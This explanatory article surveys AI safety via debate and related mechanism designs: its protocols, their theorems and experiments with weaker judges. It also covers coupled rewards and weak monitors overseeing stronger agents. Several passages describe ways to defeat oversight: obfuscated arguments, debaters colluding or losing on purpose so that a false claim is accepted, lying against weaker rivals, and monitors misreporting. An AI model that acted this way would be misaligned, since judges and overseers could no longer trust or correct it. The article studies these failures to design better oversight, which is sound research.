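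The same method works when an expert is biased on both budgets. Suppose he wants 3 more for roads than is right and 1 more for schools. The decision maker lets the expert's answer move the budgets only along a line on which each extra unit for roads takes 3 from schools. If he adds *t* units to roads, he ends up 3 − *t* short of what he wants for roads and 1 + 3*t* short for schools. His loss is the sum of the squares of these shortfalls, 10 + 10*t*², which is smallest when *t* is zero, so he does best to be honest. The other expert's answer moves the budgets along a different line, and the two answers together determine both budgets.

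According to the published version (Battaglini, 2002), full honesty is almost always possible, however large the conflict of interest, unless the two biases lie along the same line. If the second expert wanted 3 less for roads and 1 less for schools, both experts would be honest about the same trade-off, and neither would be honest about the rest. So although directly opposed interests are ideal when advisers can prove their claims, they make this method fail when advisers can't.

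The decision maker has to know the direction of each expert's bias. With quadratic losses like the one above, a secret agreement between the experts would fail because at least one of them would gain by breaking it. A binding agreement could still succeed, since there are outcomes that both experts prefer to the decision maker's choice.

### Debate as a zero-sum game

Sometimes the decision maker can't follow the whole proof, even though one exists. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose training AI systems to play the following game:

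1. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides which debater said the most useful true things.
4. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, which makes the game zero-sum.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting. They illustrate the claim with the example of counting primes. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are up to about a million (2²⁰) and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. The debaters repeat this with the half Bob chose until, after 20 rounds, only one number is left. The judge checks whether it is prime, which is far less work than checking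 a million numbers.

Irving and colleagues prove that, when the debaters play optimally, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only limited memory. A judge who only checks one agent's answer can settle questions in NP, whose correct answers have short proofs. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, has to know the correct count for each half, which no practical computer could work out for very large numbers.

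In an early experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, the judge was a program that was given only a few pixels of each picture. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Checking one step of a long argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the need for unlimited computing power. In its simplest protocol, Alice carries out the task and writes down every step. Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

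The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because no amount of computation can make a correct step wrong. For a task of *T* steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about *T* log *T*. The judge's time grows only with log *T*, and the number of questions that need human judgement stays constant. The judge must be able to question separate copies of the debaters that cannot communicate with one another.

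A second protocol allows for human judges who disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and must decide at one step whether a study is badly flawed. She states the share of human raters who would say it is, perhaps three-quarters. She and the opposing debater, Bob, then draw a random number together, which settles whether the review treats the study as flawed. If Bob thinks Alice's figure is wrong, he can stop the debate, and the judge then polls raters about that one study. The side defending the correct answer wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable.

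The number of ratings the judge needs grows with *K*², where *K* measures how far small errors in predicting the raters can shift the final answer. It does not grow with the length of the task. With the protocol's stated constants, the judge needs roughly 20 million ratings even when *K* is 1, though a tighter proof might show that far fewer are enough.

Both protocols require Alice to write out a complete argument that people could check given enough time. The honest debater also has to predict human judgements accurately. The guarantee assumes those judgements are correct, so if most raters make the same mistake, the verdict will be wrong too.

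### Flaws that neither side can find

Alice could save work by splitting her argument into parts and expanding only the part that Bob challenges, but this allows a new kind of deception. Suppose she claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She splits the possible factors into 10 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can quickly show that the number is not prime, but finding a factor is impractical, so he has to guess which range to challenge and will nearly always miss the flaw. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

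Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by letting Bob give probabilities instead of finding the flaw:

1. Alice states an answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice splits the claim into smaller claims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
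3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier probability was too high, too low or about right. She wins or loses in proportion to the gap between it and the result implied by his new probabilities.
4. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with higher stakes.
5. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

In the example, Bob can say that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Suppose Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. If the correct answer were revealed immediately, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten, averaging zero. She can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

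The guarantee depends on *d*, the number of times Alice can split a claim, and *ρ*, a measure of how sensitive her argument is to errors in its parts. An honest Alice who can answer every smaller claim earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, however powerful Bob is. For every strategy Alice might use, some Bob can limit her average payoff to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error *η*. If *ρ* is 2 and *d* is 3, an honest Alice earns at least 0.0625 on average, while an Alice who is right 60% of the time can be held to 0.0375 plus *η*. The proof chooses Bob's strategy to counter Alice's, so it assumes that he can adapt after she has settled on hers.

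Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. The bound on his work contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of smaller claims at each split. That factor is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten. Halving *η* also multiplies the bound by four.

An honest Alice needs an argument that small errors won't overturn. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the argument's sensitivity to error, *ρ*, is 4, because a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. In a chain of 10 claims that all have to be true, *ρ* is 10, since a 1% chance of error in each could add up to 10%. Alice may lose with a correct argument if small errors could overturn it. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from a false one. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main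 theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined *ρ* differently.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Experiments with language models have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in 2024 Khan and co-authors found gains from debate when the debaters could see evidence hidden from the judge. Kenton and co-authors found weak or no gains that year when the judge could see everything.

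Elasky and colleagues then tested the second case on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed and defended an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer argues alone. The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score that weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers equally.

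| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. The models argued for answers they had chosen themselves, so the experiment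 shows that critics can expose mistakes, but not whether they can expose deliberate deception.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares debate with a single consultant on claims about Covid and the climate. The judges, GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B, gained more accuracy from a correct consultant than from debate, but lost a lot of accuracy when the consultant was wrong. Debate was more robust, especially for the smaller judge, although the result depended on who spoke first and how strong the debaters were.

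Debate may help people more consistently than it helps weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models as judges, using questions about 10 scientific and technological discoveries. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the fall could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068).

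### Rewards that depend on a rival's action

Competition can also discipline agents that act rather than advise. Bergemann and colleagues consider two agents that both know the right action, a number *θ*. Each agent wants its own action to be *θ* plus its bias. The designer knows neither *θ* nor the biases, but does know how the biases are related. In the simplest case, they are equal and opposite.

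Suppose the biases are −1 and +1 and *θ* is 10. Without a fine, the agents choose 9 and 11. If the designer fines each agent 4.5 times the square of the difference between their actions, the agents choose 9.9 and 10.1 in equilibrium, which reduces the designer's total squared loss from 2 to 0.02. A large enough fine brings both actions as close to 10 as the designer likes.

Punishing disagreement does not always lead to the right action, because agents can agree on the wrong one. If the biases were −1 and +2, equal fines would pull both agents towards 10.5. A designer who knew that the second bias was always twice as large as the first and in the opposite direction could correct this by fining the second agent about twice as heavily. Bergemann and colleagues prove that suitable rewards exist whenever one bias is a known, continuous and strictly decreasing function of the other and equals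 zero when the other does.

If that knowledge is wrong, the method can fail even when the agents don't collude. Under the equal fines above, two agents each with a bias of +1 would both choose 11 and pay nothing. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to couple rewards when the biases are not related in this way.

### A weak monitor for a strong agent

A designer can also let a weaker agent control a stronger one. In another example by Bergemann and colleagues, the right action *θ* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the strong agent sees it. The monitor can't do the task, but it sees the strong agent's bias, *b*, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The monitor has a bias of its own, *w*, which the designer knows. The designer decides how much power to give the monitor:

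- With approval power, the monitor lets the agent act freely or imposes a fixed action of 1/2.
- With control over permissions, the monitor chooses which actions to allow.
- With control over rewards, the monitor chooses how much the agent earns for each action.

The table gives the designer's average squared loss when *w* is 0.1.

| Strong agent's bias | Approval | Permissions | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
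| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.010 |

When *b* is 0.3, a monitor with approval power lets the agent act, because even a biased action is usually better than 1/2. A monitor that sets permissions bans actions above 0.9, which only helps when *θ* is high. A monitor that sets rewards can subtract 0.4 from the agent's reward per unit of action, which lowers the agent's choice by 0.2 whatever *θ* is. The agent still uses everything it knows about *θ*, but its remaining bias is 0.1, the same as the monitor's.

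Giving the monitor more power is therefore not always better for the designer. A monitor that sets rewards gives an unbiased agent a bias of 0.1. If the agent's bias is either 0 or 0.3, approval is best when the chance that it is 0.3 is below about 9%, permissions are best between about 9% and 12%, and control over rewards is best above about 12%.

The designer can do better by offering the monitor a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the agent might have. The schedule exactly cancels the bias the monitor reports. It also allows two extreme actions, such as 1.8 and −0.8, with rewards that tempt the agent only if the monitor has misreported.

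Suppose the agent's bias is 0.3 and the monitor reports 0.2, hoping to leave the agent with the bias of 0.1 that the monitor prefers. The agent then takes the extreme action of 1.8 whenever *θ* is above 0.9. The monitor's average loss is about 0.056, compared with 0.01 for an honest report. It therefore reports honestly, and the agent chooses *θ*, the best possible outcome for the designer. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works even if the designer knows only a limit on the size of the monitor's bias, as long as the designer makes the extreme actions extreme enough.

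The result assumes that the designer loses nothing by giving rewards and that the agent responds to them exactly as the model predicts. The monitor must also observe the agent's bias precisely. If the monitor honestly misread a bias of 0.3 as 0.25, the agent would take the extreme action 5% of the time, and the designer would lose about 0.036. With the same error, the designer would lose only about 0.023 under ordinary control over rewards.

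### Rivals who cooperate or are badly matched

Debaters in a zero-sum debate gain nothing by cooperating if they care only about winning. But suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and both debaters also gain *s* if the judge accepts a particular false claim. A debater who can expose the claim gets 1 for doing so and *s* − 1 for letting it pass, so he will lose on purpose if *s* is above 2. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols that offer a way around this problem by letting a judge efficiently check a single agent's work without a rival.

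A debater can also do better by lying when its rival is less able. Suppose an honest debater convinces the judge 80% of the time, while a liar wins unless the rival exposes the lie. If the rival exposes 70% of lies, a liar wins only 30% of debates, so honesty is the better strategy. If a weaker rival exposes only 10%, a liar wins 90% of debates, so lying is better.

The theorems protect a judge only if the honest debater is strong enough for the task. Even the 2023 protocols, which allow the dishonest debater to be far more powerful, need an honest debater that can carry out the whole task. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Engels and co-authors that compared four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

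A defender could set a model against a copy of itself so that the two are equally capable, but a copy is probably also the rival most likely to share the model's aims.
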